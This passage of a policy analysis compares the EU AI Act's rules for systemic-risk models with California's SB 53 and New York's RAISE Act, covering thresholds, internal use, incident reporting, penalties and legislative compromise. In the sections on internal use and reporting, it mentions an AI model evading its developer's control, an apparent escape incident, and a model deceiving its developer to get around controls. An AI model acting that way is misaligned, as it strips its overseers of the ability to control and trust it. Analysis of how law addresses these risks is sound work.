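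Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

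| | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | Placing the model on the EU market | Training a frontier model, or starting to | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26, as part of the definition | 10^26, as part of the definition |
| Company size | No minimum | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
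| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

#### Internal use

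The American laws apply before a model is released. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The doubt about whether EU oversight begins before release therefore comes from the design of the EU's law, and other frontier laws can avoid it.

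The states might still never hear about an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face. Both laws require a report if a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A break-in that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would meet neither condition. The developer would have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider in this respect because it includes serious harm to property.

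#### Thresholds and smaller companies

California's and New York's laws rely on compute even more heavily than the EU's does, because neither lets a regulator designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Their threshold is also ten times higher than the EU's, so it covers far fewer models. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

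The revenue test adds another gap, because a start-up that trains a model above the threshold has to publish basic information and report incidents but does not need a safety framework. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such laws may miss risks from highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or deploy. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

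The New York law does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither state's frontier law would cover a biased hiring tool, whereas the AI Act has rules for the tool's maker and users.

#### Penalties and powers

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so for the largest developers it can be hundreds of times the most either state could impose for a first violation. The Commission can also test a model and order its withdrawal, and neither state law contains a comparable power.

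Neither state requires approval before a model is released, but both can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A company with a vague framework may also be harder to catch than one with precise commitments. The Code of Practice has a similar weakness because it also lets companies choose their own limits.

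The American laws are better at informing the public. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that similar disclosures under the AI Act go to regulators. New York will publish a list of registered large developers, while the Commission has not yet published a list of systemic-risk models. New York will also charge those developers for the cost of supervision. A similar fee could help the AI Office hire staff, but Parliament's negotiators opposed one in 2023.

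#### Compromise in the American laws

Political compromise weakened these separate frontier laws too, as it did the EU's rules for ordinary models. California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment in New York cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the main duties to companies above the revenue threshold.

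This comparison covers only what the laws require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is too early to assess how the European, Californian and South Korean rules will affect companies' practices or actual harm.

### Did rules for present harms crowd out rules for catastrophic risks?

The Commission designed the AI Act for harms such as biased hiring and unsafe products. That work may have used up the time and political support needed for a law on catastrophic risks, which would be a serious loss. But it may also have given lawmakers a bill to which they could add rules that they could not have passed as a separate law.

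The timing supports the second possibility. When ChatGPT appeared, the Commission's proposal was 19 months old and Parliament had not fixed its position. Negotiators reached a deal on frontier models about a year after ChatGPT's release. If a separate bill had been proposed in January 2023 and had taken as long as the AI Act, it would have passed in early 2026, almost two years after the Act. A shorter bill might have passed sooner, but California, which dealt with frontier models separately, did not pass a law until September 2025.

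Putting the model duties in the same law as the use-based rules also made them harder to block. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and needed only one more government to stop the Act in the Council. But blocking the Act would also have meant losing the bans and the high-risk rules, after more than two years of work. They would have had much less to lose in a vote on frontier models alone. Combining the rules also put the rest of the Act at risk, because the dispute over models nearly ended the negotiations in November 2023.

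Carey argues that lawmakers' rigid commitment to the risk-based framework made it harder for them to react to systems like ChatGPT. The drafts support this, since both the Council and Parliament tried to attach their model rules to those for high-risk uses. Opponents could also cite the Act's focus on uses as a reason not to regulate models, and the model rules in the final text depend on a model being placed on the market.

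These points show that the use-based design delayed and shaped the model rules, but not that it crowded them out. Showing that would require evidence of a serious proposal on catastrophic risk that officials or lawmakers dropped because the AI Act took priority. The negotiating drafts and published accounts of the talks do not appear to contain such a proposal.

When experts later drafted the Code of Practice, by contrast, catastrophic risks displaced present harms to some extent. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to fundamental rights. The four risks that every signatory must assess are mostly traditional concerns of AI safety, and Carey calls the Code's treatment of fundamental rights a demotion. Lawmakers had practical reasons when they later postponed the high-risk duties, so the postponement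 is not evidence of the same displacement.

Addressing present harms does not always compete with preventing catastrophes. Kutterer cites a hypothesis by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen that existing harms, such as disinformation, can make existential catastrophes more likely. Some duties also help with both. A developer that documents its training data helps toolmakers look for bias and helps the AI Office understand what the model may be able to do.

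California is an imperfect guide to what the EU would have done without the AI Act. It has a different legal system, is home to many of the companies concerned, and passed SB 53 after the EU had published its Code. There is fairly good evidence that the existing bill brought binding model rules to Europe sooner. The evidence on whether a separate law would have been stricter is much weaker. Such a law could have covered internal use from the start, as SB 53 does, but the governments that resisted the model rules in 2023 would also have voted on it.
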